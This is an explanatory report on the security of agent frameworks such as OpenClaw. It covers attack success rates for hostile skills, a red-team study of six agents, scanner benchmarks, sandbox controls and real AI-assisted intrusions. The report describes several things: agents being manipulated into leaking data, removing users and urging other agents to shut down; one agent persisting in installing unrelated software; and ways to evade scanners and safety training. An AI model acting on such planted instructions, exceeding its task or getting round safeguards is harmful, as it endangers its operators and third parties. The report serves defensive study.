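| SeClaw | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Codex | 66.7% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 30.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

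On OpenClaw, changing the model raised the rate of successful attacks from 43.3% to 100%, while with Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing the framework lowered it from 73.3% to 3.3%. A framework's effect also depends on the model. NemoClaw greatly reduced successful attacks with GPT-5.4 but did not reduce them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An operator who switches models therefore can't assume that a framework will be as safe as it was when tested with a different model.

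Each percentage comes from only 30 cases, so small differences mean little. For example, 43.3% is 13 successes out of 30. If those cases were a random sample of a larger set, the rate for the whole set could plausibly be between about 27% and 61%.

SeClaw's low rates came with weaker performance on ordinary tasks. In the skill trigger cases, it completed an average of 68.3% of them, compared with 82.5% for OpenClaw. SeClaw's website and the AutoRedClaw code appear under the name of the same research group, SaFo Lab, so an independent test of SeClaw would be stronger evidence.

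An earlier comparison, from April 2026, suggests that the framework can matter more than the model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tried 205 cases on OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies had built on it. Success rates ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for Tencent's QClaw. The products used different models, so these rates can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the model. However, the researchers ran OpenClaw with two models, one of which was also used in Moonshot AI's KimiClaw, so OpenClaw and KimiClaw can be compared on the same model.

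| Framework | Model | Successful attacks out of 205 | Without information gathering, out of 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 14 |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 24 |
| KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 50 |

Changing the model on OpenClaw added 10 successful attacks, while keeping the model and changing the framework added 34. The first difference could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. The pattern remains in the last column, which leaves out cases such as listing a computer's network connections, an everyday task for administrators. "Framework" here covers everything Moonshot added or configured differently, so the comparison doesn't show which feature was responsible.

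Most of these cases appear to be dangerous requests made directly to the agent, such as asking it to search its command history for passwords. They therefore simulate an attack by an outsider who can already give the agent orders. Wang and colleagues provide useful evidence that frameworks differ, but the rates they report don't measure how often a hostile skill would succeed.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

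Fixed test cases can miss attacks that develop over a long conversation. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited 20 AI researchers to try to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks in February. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine. The agents handled email and had access to a Discord server, where people other than their owners could give them instructions.

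The researchers identified at least ten serious security breaches. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when someone asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the email that contained it. An agent also caught an impostor who had copied its owner's display name, then accepted the same impostor in a new private channel, where it couldn't see the earlier conversation.

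In the case closest to a hostile extension, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a shared rulebook, or "constitution", and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added harmful instructions disguised as special holidays. The agent refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until it complied. The agent removed people from the Discord server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down.

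Some attacks failed. The agents spotted hostile instructions in encoded text and in an image, and one refused to forge the sender of an email. Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attack, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the study. The researchers did not intend to estimate one, because they wanted to show only that agents can fail in these ways, which takes a single well-documented case.

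In OpenClaw's post on security, Steinberger objected that this was not a normal installation, and the paper largely confirms this. The agents had unrestricted shell access, administrator rights in some cases and no limits on their tools. The first version listed these settings without explaining that they departed from the defaults. In a revised version, the researchers acknowledge this and call their setup a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system". They kept the phrase "realistic deployment settings" in the abstract, so his complaint about the framing is still partly justified.

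Although the agents were not sandboxed, each ran on a separate virtual machine, away from its owner's personal files. In that respect, the setup was safer than an ordinary installation on a laptop.

How much the objection matters depends on the attack. The impersonation and the leaked emails required letting untrusted people talk to the agent, which OpenClaw advises against. The findings therefore have little bearing on a private assistant that answers only its owner, but are more relevant to a company or club that puts one agent in a shared channel despite the advice. An agent can disclose an email without administrator rights, so those rights don't explain these failures.

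A private agent may still receive emails from strangers. In one test, a researcher sent an agent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. The problem shown by the rulebook attack also extends beyond this setup, because a hostile skill can tell an agent to fetch instructions from a page the publisher controls, as money-radar did on ClawHub, without the publisher having to contact the agent. Steinberger's objection is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the kinds of failure the study found.

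### From test rates to ordinary use

A 70% success rate in a laboratory may overstate the share of people who would be harmed by installing a hostile skill, because researchers often choose a task that leads the agent straight to the attack. On a real machine, the agent might never open the skill. *Surviving the Router* (2026) accounts for this with a test in which a hostile skill must be selected from among about 80,000 others before it can do anything. The test uses 75 requests, 51 of which need more than one skill.

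A low risk in each session can still add up, because an installed skill stays on the machine. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent opens a hostile skill in one session out of five and obeys it half the time. The chance of harm is then 10% per session. If every session is independent, the chance of harm at least once in 20 sessions is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Published rates can also be too low, because real attackers can tailor an attack to one model. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that an attack method called POISE succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-5.2 in Codex, on 25 tasks from Skill-Inject. In the original study, the same model and coding agent followed only 18.3% of the obviously harmful instructions. The later test used a different selection of attacks, so the method may not account for the whole increase, but a model's resistance to simple attacks is clearly a poor predictor of its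 resistance to better ones.

These experiments can show that an attack works under stated conditions and whether changing the model or the framework makes it less likely to work, but not how often it happens to ordinary users. Measuring that frequency would require records of how many people have hostile skills installed, how often their agents open them, what those agents can reach, and whether anything stops the harmful action. Researchers would also need to count failed attempts, which the targets have no reason to report.

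Most of these results come from models that newer ones have since replaced. *SkillSecurer* cites success rates of 34% to 57% for skill attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version of the Sonnet model that Schmotz and colleagues tested. *Conartist* (November 2026) extends testing on OpenClaw to Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models. Its 11 scenarios test attacks that split a harmful aim into several innocent-looking steps. The scenarios concern prompt injection in general, so a model that resisted all of them could still follow a malicious installed skill, which it has more reason to treat as legitimate guidance.

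## Tests of scanners, permissions and sandboxes

Agents often obey a hostile skill once someone has installed it, so registries try to catch such skills before installation, and operators can limit what an installed skill can do. Researchers have tested scanners on thousands of skills but have tested permissions and sandboxes much less.

A signature scanner compares a skill's files with known malware, looking for an exact match of digital fingerprints or for telltale pieces of code. It is fast and rarely flags a harmless skill, but it can't detect an attack that nobody has recorded. Many tools add fixed rules for risky patterns, such as code that reads saved passwords.

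Some scanners use a language model to check whether a skill's instructions and scripts fit its stated purpose. They can catch new attacks, including ones written in plain English, but their results depend on the model's judgement.

Observed execution means running the skill in a sandbox and recording which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. This gives direct evidence of harm, but only of harm that happens during the run.

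The meeting-notes skill that drops one speaker's lines could get past all three checks. Its script matches no known malware, a model might overlook the extra line of code, and a recorded run would show an ordinary edit to a text file.

### How ClawHub scans skills

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced a scanning pipeline with VirusTotal. The pipeline packs a skill's files into one bundle and computes the bundle's fingerprint. If VirusTotal has already reviewed an identical bundle, ClawHub reuses the result. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the bundle for antivirus scanning and a review by Code Insight, VirusTotal's tool based on Google's Gemini. Depending on the verdict, the skill is approved, given a warning or blocked from download. Skills are rescanned daily.

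Attacks can get past each stage. Changing a single character gives a known bad skill a new fingerprint, so it needs a fresh scan. Antivirus engines examine the files in the bundle, but ClawHavoc's skills kept their malware on other sites. Padding a file can get it past reviewers that skip very large files, as omnicogg showed. A skill flagged as suspicious carries a warning but remains available. Daily rescans can catch malware that antivirus companies have only just learned to recognise, but not a change that the publisher makes on an outside server. OpenClaw acknowledged in February that a carefully written prompt injection would not appear in a threat database.

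By June, VirusTotal was one of three sources of evidence for ClawScan, a reviewer that OpenClaw describes as an OpenAI Codex agent. The other two were ClawHub's own fixed rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines rules with a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and mismatches between what a skill claims and what it does. ClawScan considers these results along with the skill's origin and moderation history, then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. A SkillSpector warning does not block a skill by itself.

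The three scanners seldom flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared their results for 67,453 skills. Of the skills with at least one flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged 14. Fifty of the 206 had no flag from any scanner, and ClawScan relied on other evidence for those.

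The researchers, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, see the disagreement as a reason to combine scanners that look for different things. That is reasonable, but their data can't show whether ClawScan combines them well, because they compared the scanners with ClawScan's own verdicts, not with human decisions. One skill labelled suspicious controls a Roku television device and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It is a genuine tool, but it can also receive commands through Telegram, which its description doesn't make clear.

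ClawHub's *Security Audits* tells users to distinguish a skill's risk level, which describes how much power the skill has, from its audit status, which describes how to react. A skill that publishes posts can carry medium risk because it acts through the user's account, even if it works exactly as described.

OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) lets anyone run scanners and a reviewing agent on their own computer, with settings that OpenClaw says match ClawHub's. Its documentation includes a test on a deliberately malicious skill that summarises spreadsheets but also prints the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords. Cisco's scanner rated the skill safe, but SkillSpector flagged it as needing caution.

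Researchers who find an attack that ClawHub missed can propose better scanner settings, which maintainers check against a public benchmark. An attacker can run the same scanner privately and revise a skill until it passes. The settings published in July did not include VirusTotal, so a skill that passes the local test may still fail ClawHub's.

### Detection rates and false alarms

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. They made the other 3,214 by having a language model hide attacks in ordinary skills, and kept a skill only if, in a test run, its attack took effect or the agent recognised and refused it. For the harmless set, they took the most downloaded skills that had passed ClawHub's checks.

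| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
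| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners in the table that used language models caught far more attacks but also raised more false alarms. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate is probably understated, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's checks, which included VirusTotal.

On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal's detection rate rose to 87.9%. Most of those skills delivered malware through a fake required program, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of that group. It caught only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials directly. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, removed duplicates from the 703, leaving 193, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. A scanner can therefore score well on real attacks largely by recognising one campaign.

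Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from several collections. The best overall was skill-vetter, a set of written checks that a coding agent follows. With the model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's fixed rules raised no false alarms but caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills. ClawHub uses those rules only as one input to ClawScan, so 7.4% isn't the detection rate of the whole site.

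A more expensive model did not improve skill-vetter overall. With GPT-5.4, it caught slightly more malicious skills (94.6%) but wrongly flagged 30.8% of harmless ones. At the prices Yang and colleagues used, checking 100,000 skills would cost about $116 with Qwen3.6 and about $50,600 with GPT-5.4.

*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) combined model review with observed execution. Its June benchmark had 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills from ClawHub. ClawScan flagged 29 of the malicious skills and VirusTotal flagged 15. Of the 19 malicious skills that relied on prompt injection, ClawScan flagged three and VirusTotal flagged none.

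The researchers' own tool flagged all 78 and none of the harmless skills, and found enough evidence in sandbox runs to call six of them malicious. There are several reasons to doubt the perfect score:

- The researchers designed both the tool and the benchmark.
- Some skills they call malicious seem only vulnerable, such as one that saves unchecked user input to the agent's memory.
- With four different models as the judge, the share of skills flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%. If that comparison used the same 100 skills, the 95% must include at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones.

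The tool ran a skill in the sandbox only if VirusTotal or ClawScan had also flagged it, so these runs could not expose an attack that both had missed.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that running a skill helps detect whether it is malicious. The same model judged 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills with and without a record of a sandbox run. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alerts that are correct, rose from 0.70 to 0.85 with the record, and to 0.89 when the model also had the results of fixed rules. That last version caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, in its default mode, caught more malicious skills but wrongly flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones.

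In these runs, the agent skipped dangerous steps and recorded that the skill's instructions had included them. An attack could still go undetected if the agent never reached the dangerous step, so Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a clean run does not prove a skill is harmless.

### Harm spread across prose, code and downloads

An attacker can split an attack between a skill's instructions and its script. The instructions might tell the agent to save a settings file, and the script might later read that file and send data to the address in it. Each half looks routine, so a scanner has to check them together to detect the attack.

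In MalSkillBench, Sentry's scanner caught 99.8% of split attacks of this kind and AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.1%, probably because the script still has to do something visible. Attacks written entirely in prose were harder for most tools. AI-Infra-Guard caught 74.8% of those, and only 35.8% of the attacks that planted biased or false content in the agent's answers. Ordinary skills also tell an agent what role to play and how to answer, so the scanner has to determine whether an instruction serves the user. Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of the prose attacks, although the paper's abstract describes the strongest detector as collapsing on them.

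Downloads are harder to check because the publisher can replace a harmless program with a harmful one after a scanner has followed the link and examined it. A registry can't sensibly ban every skill that downloads something, since many useful skills install other programs. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SkillSpector flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a tool for programmers, because someone might compromise its download site.

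### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 0.16% are malicious, the share Liu and colleagues confirmed in their collection. Suppose also that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. These scanner rates are illustrative, but not far from the best result Yang and colleagues measured.

160 malicious skills × 95% = 152 correct alerts

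99,840 harmless skills × 5% = 4,992 false alerts

152 ÷ (152 + 4,992) ≈ 3%

About 97 of every 100 alerts would be false alarms, because harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones. At ten minutes per alert, a person would need about 857 hours to check them all. The table shows the same calculation with measured rates.

| Scanner | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Malicious skills missed |
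|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative scanner | 152 | 4,992 | 3% | 8 |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 149 | 6,290 | 2.3% | 11 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 157 | 23,388 | 0.7% | 3 |
| VirusTotal | 35 | 100 | 26% | 125 |

The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. If 4.2% of skills were malicious, as the much less certain estimate from Liu and colleagues' follow-up suggests, about 45% of the illustrative scanner's alerts would be correct.

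A second scanner could help sort the alerts. If it had the same rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would confirm 144 of the correct alerts and about 250 of the false ones, so 37% of the confirmed alerts would be correct. Real scanners may do worse. When Guo and colleagues required agreement among one of the two strongest skill scanners and two tools built for other purposes, false alarms fell below 2%, but detection fell to about 36%.

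Even a false-alarm rate of 5% may be optimistic for unfamiliar skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, on skills from sources it had not seen. The classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports that the language models it tested as judges wrongly flagged at least 87% of harmless skills when set to catch 99% of malicious ones.

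ClawHub's moderators have handled many false alarms. In the month that OpenClaw described, roughly two-thirds of the issues they closed (about 460 of more than 700) were appeals against misfired flags. This share isn't a false-alarm rate, because attackers have little reason to appeal and many honest authors may ignore a warning. At the end of May, 25,504 skills had a "suspicious" label, more than 50 times the number of those appeals.

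An author can request another scan with a single command, and may be able to appeal if ClawHub has hidden the listing. A banned publisher can use a separate form. A new scan helps if the author has fixed or explained what caused the alert, but may produce the same false alert if nothing has changed.

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms, and 36% of them concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data. One scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user, because the skill sent a secret key to the service that had issued it. Koc and colleagues found that SkillSpector flagged possible data theft in 1,196 skills that ClawScan classified as clean and 996 that it classified as suspicious.

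Because ClawHub leaves suspicious skills available, a false alarm does less damage to an honest author. But when more than a third of skills have the same label, users have good reason to ignore it. Stricter standards would make this worse. According to Yang and colleagues, SkillSpector's own scoring would advise against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it has checked. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of popular ClawHub skills failed its audit.

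### One harmful skill under three controls

An operator can also limit the damage from a skill that gets past the scanners. Suppose the publisher of the meeting-notes skill changes its script to search the computer for saved keys and upload them to the publisher's server. The publisher also changes the instructions to tell the agent to email the finished notes to the attendees and to an "archive" address, which belongs to the publisher. The operator has asked the agent to write up a meeting and send out the notes.

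Permissions are standing rules about which tools and data an agent may use. This agent needs shell access to run the script and email access to send the notes. An operator who sets permissions tool by tool would therefore allow both, and both attacks would work. A narrower rule that allows email only to colleagues would block the copy to the publisher but wouldn't affect the script.

With per-action approval, the framework pauses before each tool call and asks the operator to approve it. The first request is to run clean.py on the transcript. The operator expects this and approves it, and the whole script then runs without another request. The second request shows the email's recipients. A careful operator might notice the strange address, but one who has already approved 30 emails that day might not.

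In a sandbox that contains only the transcript and the notes folder, with no network connection, the script finds no keys and can't upload anything. The email still goes out because the framework sends it through an account the operator connected for this purpose.

| Control | Script that uploads saved keys | Extra copy of the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the shell and email | Not stopped | Not stopped |
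| Permission to email colleagues only | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Approval of each action | Stopped only if the operator reads the script first | Stopped if the operator notices the address |
| Sandbox with two folders and no network | Stopped | Not stopped |

Hossain and colleagues describe a real skill that was subject to almost none of these controls. The skill, called "update", was presented as a daily tool for updating other skills. VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner had both marked it as suspicious, but the agent never received that warning. When the researchers asked for a routine version check, the agent tried to install an unrelated trading program. It failed only because it lacked administrator rights, and it kept trying for another seven minutes. The installation would probably have succeeded on a machine that grants those rights without a password, as many automated build machines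 do. An approval request would have let the operator ask why an updater needed trading software.

The same researchers examined logs from tests of four skills. Almost all the attacks they confirmed used tools that run commands, write files, install skills or start other agents, while tools that only read data accounted for very few. This supports removing powerful tools from agents that don't need them. But the evidence is limited because the agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, and the researchers counted log events, and one misbehaving session can produce many of these.

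### Products that restrict an agent

NemoClaw installs NVIDIA's OpenShell as a protected environment around OpenClaw. Limits outside the agent are useful because an attacker who has manipulated the model still has to get past them. NemoClaw is one of the few such products with results from outside researchers, and in Li and colleagues' tests its protection against installed skills depended heavily on the model.

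Steinberger also recommends that people who use OpenAI's models run OpenClaw through Codex. Codex's Guardian feature checks each action, so the operator doesn't have to choose between approving every request and approving none. That could reduce the fatigue that makes people click "yes" without reading, but he gives no figures for how many harmful actions Guardian stops or how many useful ones it blocks.

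Li and colleagues did not test Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit or OpenClaw Enterprise. Microsoft's toolkit is meant to check an agent's actions against an organisation's rules, which would help only if the rules were narrow enough to catch the harmful action. A company choosing between such products needs to know how many attacks succeed with the protection on and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, and it can't learn either from a list of features.

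The second figure matters because stricter controls can make an agent less useful. Steinberger concedes that ordinary users lose some features when the lists of permitted actions are tighter. The maintainers also accepted that some things would stop working for people who ran OpenClaw alone on one machine, where the old settings had been fine. Most of the changes addressed attacks that most users never face, on agents shared by several people. Steinberger argues that the changes are justified because companies now run OpenClaw in those riskier conditions.

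That is a good argument for strict settings on shared agents, but a weaker one for imposing the same limits on everyone. A person who uses OpenClaw alone needs less protection from other users, but can still install a hostile skill. A sandbox would address that danger more directly, but OpenClaw leaves it off by default. Turning it on for everyone would break some legitimate skills, and users might then switch it off. In tests by Li and colleagues, the agent likewise completed fewer ordinary tasks on NemoClaw with GPT-5.4.

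### Misuse of access that the task needs

A sandbox can limit a skill to the access its task requires, but the skill can still do harm with that access. The meeting-notes skill could send notes to the wrong person, and a calendar skill could delete the wrong appointments. An operator can reduce the damage by having the agent save emails as drafts, restricting recipients, setting spending limits and keeping backups. Each of these makes the agent less convenient to use.

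Unit 42 recommends monitoring a skill's outgoing connections and comparing them with its documentation. This would expose a script that secretly uploads keys, but not money-radar, the skill that presented referral links as financial advice, because its instructions openly told the agent to fetch the product list from the publisher's website.

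## Operators who misuse a framework, and what the law requires

Scanners, permissions and sandboxes protect operators from other people's code. They don't stop a malicious operator, who can delete any safeguard from a private copy without approval from a maintainer or a registry.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, weeks after AutoGPT appeared, someone gave a modified copy, called ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity and showed its progress on YouTube. ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Its plan, which Futurism reproduced, had three steps: search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results, and work out how to use the weapons in its long-term planning. It got no further than a few searches.

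ChaosGPT was closer to a stunt than an attack. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* noted that agents of the time struggled with long-term planning and repeated their mistakes, but warned that individual bad actors posed a serious risk. One person was able to set ChaosGPT's goal, and the main obstacle was the agent's poor ability to pursue it.

### Confirmed intrusions in 2025 and 2026

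By late 2025, attackers had agents that could do real damage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes software that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to divide an attack into small technical tasks and give them to several copies of Claude. The copies carried out the tasks with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Claude Code is a commercial product, but MCP is an open standard, and many of the security-testing tools were open-source.

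Taiwan's digital ministry said the attackers who targeted Taiwanese government agencies in July 2026 had combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). A day before the ministry's statement, the Israeli security company Dream had published findings about a campaign against an unnamed Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's.

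SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) summarizes Dream's much more detailed account. According to that summary, the attackers combined OpenClaw with Hermes, another open-source agent framework. They ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or method, in 12 waves over about four days. The agents cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Between waves, they searched public sources for techniques suited to the systems they had found. They also discarded seven supposed weaknesses that turned out not to exist.

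The ministry confirmed the attack but described it as a hybrid operation, which suggests it was not fully autonomous. A security researcher told Reuters that a capable person had still chosen the targets and set the objective. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders can't check its figures.

Unit 42 reported a less successful campaign by a Chinese-speaking operator who ran the model DeepSeek through Hermes and gave it orders on Telegram. In one session in May 2026, the agent investigated an automation program, found few installations worth attacking and looked for a better target. It chose n8n, another automation tool, and found 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and identified three running vulnerable versions. The attack failed because it needed a form open to anyone, and the forms the agent found required a login.

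The same operator had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The agent then exposed the operation when it was asked to start a file server and shared the operator's whole home directory, including keys, target lists and logs of its own sessions.

In other cases, the framework's role is less clear. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found attackers experimenting with OpenClaw in test environments. It also linked a suspected Chinese group to the use of two open-source security agents, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. CyberInsider reports that Google later discovered an attacker's server containing OpenClaw components. The server became a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets,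 but the report doesn't establish which parts of that work OpenClaw did.

### What the framework added

The attackers used a ready-made open-source framework to let a model run commands, remember the results and try again, though they could have written their own software to do this.

| Case | Open-source components | What they added to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | MCP and security-testing tools, used with Claude Code | A way to run tools and combine many small tasks | Break-ins at government and infrastructure targets in several countries |
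| Taiwan, July 2026 | OpenClaw and Hermes | Several agents working at once and adapting between waves | By Dream's account, 85 accounts and over 2,500 personnel records |
| Campaign reported by Unit 42 | Hermes | Command execution, control by Telegram and reusable skills | No confirmed break-in by the agent, though manual attacks succeeded |
| Server reported by CyberInsider | OpenClaw components | Saved instructions and memory, though their exact use is unclear | Over 23,800 stolen secrets on the dashboard |

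Skills and memory let an operator reuse what worked. Pogorelec reports a case called BOSSAI, in which one operator connected more than ten models to attack tools and directed them through the chat apps WeChat and LINE. The operator carried instructions and details about targets from one campaign to the next. The targets included emergency services in Taiwan and universities in Thailand. Several tools ran without approval prompts, which saved the operator time but would have been a safety problem in legitimate use.

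Some frameworks also make it easier to get around a model's safety training. Hermes came with a skill for this, according to Unit 42, and its operator added two more skills, for finding and attacking targets. Dream's attackers simply claimed to be doing authorised security testing.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, argue that the most dangerous attackers will increasingly differ from the rest in the software they use around a model. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the highest possible risk score, although dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many distinct techniques as its 30. The researchers attribute the score to how the group's software linked the stages of an attack without waiting for a person.

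This evidence is weaker than it looks. The argument rests mainly on one group, and Anthropic's risk score already includes how much the model contributed to the harm, so a campaign in which Claude did most of the work would tend to score highly whatever the reason. The score also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and the researchers chose accounts for which they had detailed records.

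The campaigns reported by Unit 42 and Dream suggest that an attack's success also depends on the target. The attackers Dream described found test functions left open to the public and passwords that followed predictable patterns, while the agent Unit 42 studied couldn't get past login requirements. In both cases the framework let one operation examine many targets quickly, but attackers broke in only where someone had left a weakness. According to CyberInsider, Google had not seen attackers use agents to carry out the whole process of discovering unknown flaws and exploiting them in real systems.

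Known cases probably overrepresent careless operators. Unit 42 and Google each found a server that its owner had left exposed, and Dream obtained its attackers' whole workspace. A company such as Anthropic can examine suspicious activity on its own service, but not how someone uses a model they run at home. The number of reported cases therefore cannot show how common such misuse is.

### Account bans and stolen keys

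Even when the framework is a private copy, the company that runs the model can refuse a request or close the operator's account. OpenAI had already disabled an account it believed belonged to the operator in Unit 42's report when Unit 42 contacted the company. Unit 42 thinks refusals by Western companies' models probably helped push the operator towards DeepSeek. If so, the ban limited which models the operator could use but did not end the campaign.

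A company must also avoid blocking people who test systems with permission, since their requests can look identical to an attacker's. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now sends some of these requests through a verification programme for security professionals. The programme is a form of the certification proposed for Douceur's multiple-identity problem, and it makes a false claim of authorisation less useful.

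Attackers can avoid bans by using someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who steal API keys, the secret strings that let software use a model at the owner's expense. A stolen key also makes the attack look like the owner's activity. One hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group found services that automatically register new accounts and rotate between them.

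An operator whose account is banned can continue with someone else's API key until the provider detects the unusual use or the key's owner revokes it. An operator can also spread requests across several companies' models, as the person behind the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer did. Someone with enough computing power can avoid providers altogether by running a downloaded model.

Anthropic says public frameworks such as PentAGI now give anyone who downloads them much of the software that the 2025 espionage group had assembled. Anthropic's bans can prevent a copy from using Claude, but the copy can still work with another model.

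### Hosting, registries and criminal law

GitHub and ClawHub can remove the copies they host, and a cloud company can shut down a server used in an attack, but none can erase a copy from the attacker's computer. An attacker may also work from a victim's machine. In one credential-theft campaign described by CyberInsider, the attacker ran the agents from a company's compromised cloud account, so the agents' traffic came from legitimate addresses. The attacker built and launched the operation in under six hours, which gave the host little time to intervene.

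Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, whichever agent framework or model the attacker uses. An EU directive from 2013 also requires member states to criminalise supplying programs designed or adapted primarily for such attacks, if the supplier intends them to be used that way. A skill written to steal passwords could meet that description, but a general framework such as OpenClaw is much less likely to, because most of its functions serve ordinary tasks.

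Enforcing the law against an operator depends on finding them and getting cooperation from the country where they live. Taiwan's ministry attributed the July attack only to an overseas source. Unit 42 traced the attack's operator to Zhuhai, China, and published two online aliases, but reported no arrest. Anthropic shares findings with authorities, which can help an investigation.

### Manufacturers and stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

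Legislators have more influence over companies that sell agents than over criminals who copy them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the European market. It covers products supplied commercially, which can include free products if the supplier makes money from them in another way. It gives different duties to manufacturers and open-source software stewards.

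A manufacturer develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source software intended for commercial use and ensures that it remains viable. People who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for have no duties under the Act.

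| | Manufacturer | Open-source software steward |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Secure design and default settings, checks on outside components and security updates | A documented security policy, support for handling flaws and cooperation with authorities |
| Flaws to report | Those that attackers are actively exploiting in its product | The same kind, to the extent that the steward helps develop the software |
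| Incidents to report | Severe incidents affecting the product's security | Severe incidents affecting systems the steward provides for development |
| Reporting starts | 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2027, on a literal reading |
| Other duties start | 11 December 2027 | 11 December 2027 |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

Manufacturers and stewards have different reporting dates because their duties come from different articles of the Act. Article 14, which took effect in September, applies to manufacturers. Article 24 extends parts of Article 14 to stewards but has no early start date. A steward could still report voluntarily before Article 24 takes effect.

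Suppose a company sells an assistant built on OpenClaw and learns that criminals are using a flaw to escape its sandbox. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours to the responsible national computer emergency team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about the attacks, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. These duties also cover products that companies sold before the rest of the Act takes effect.

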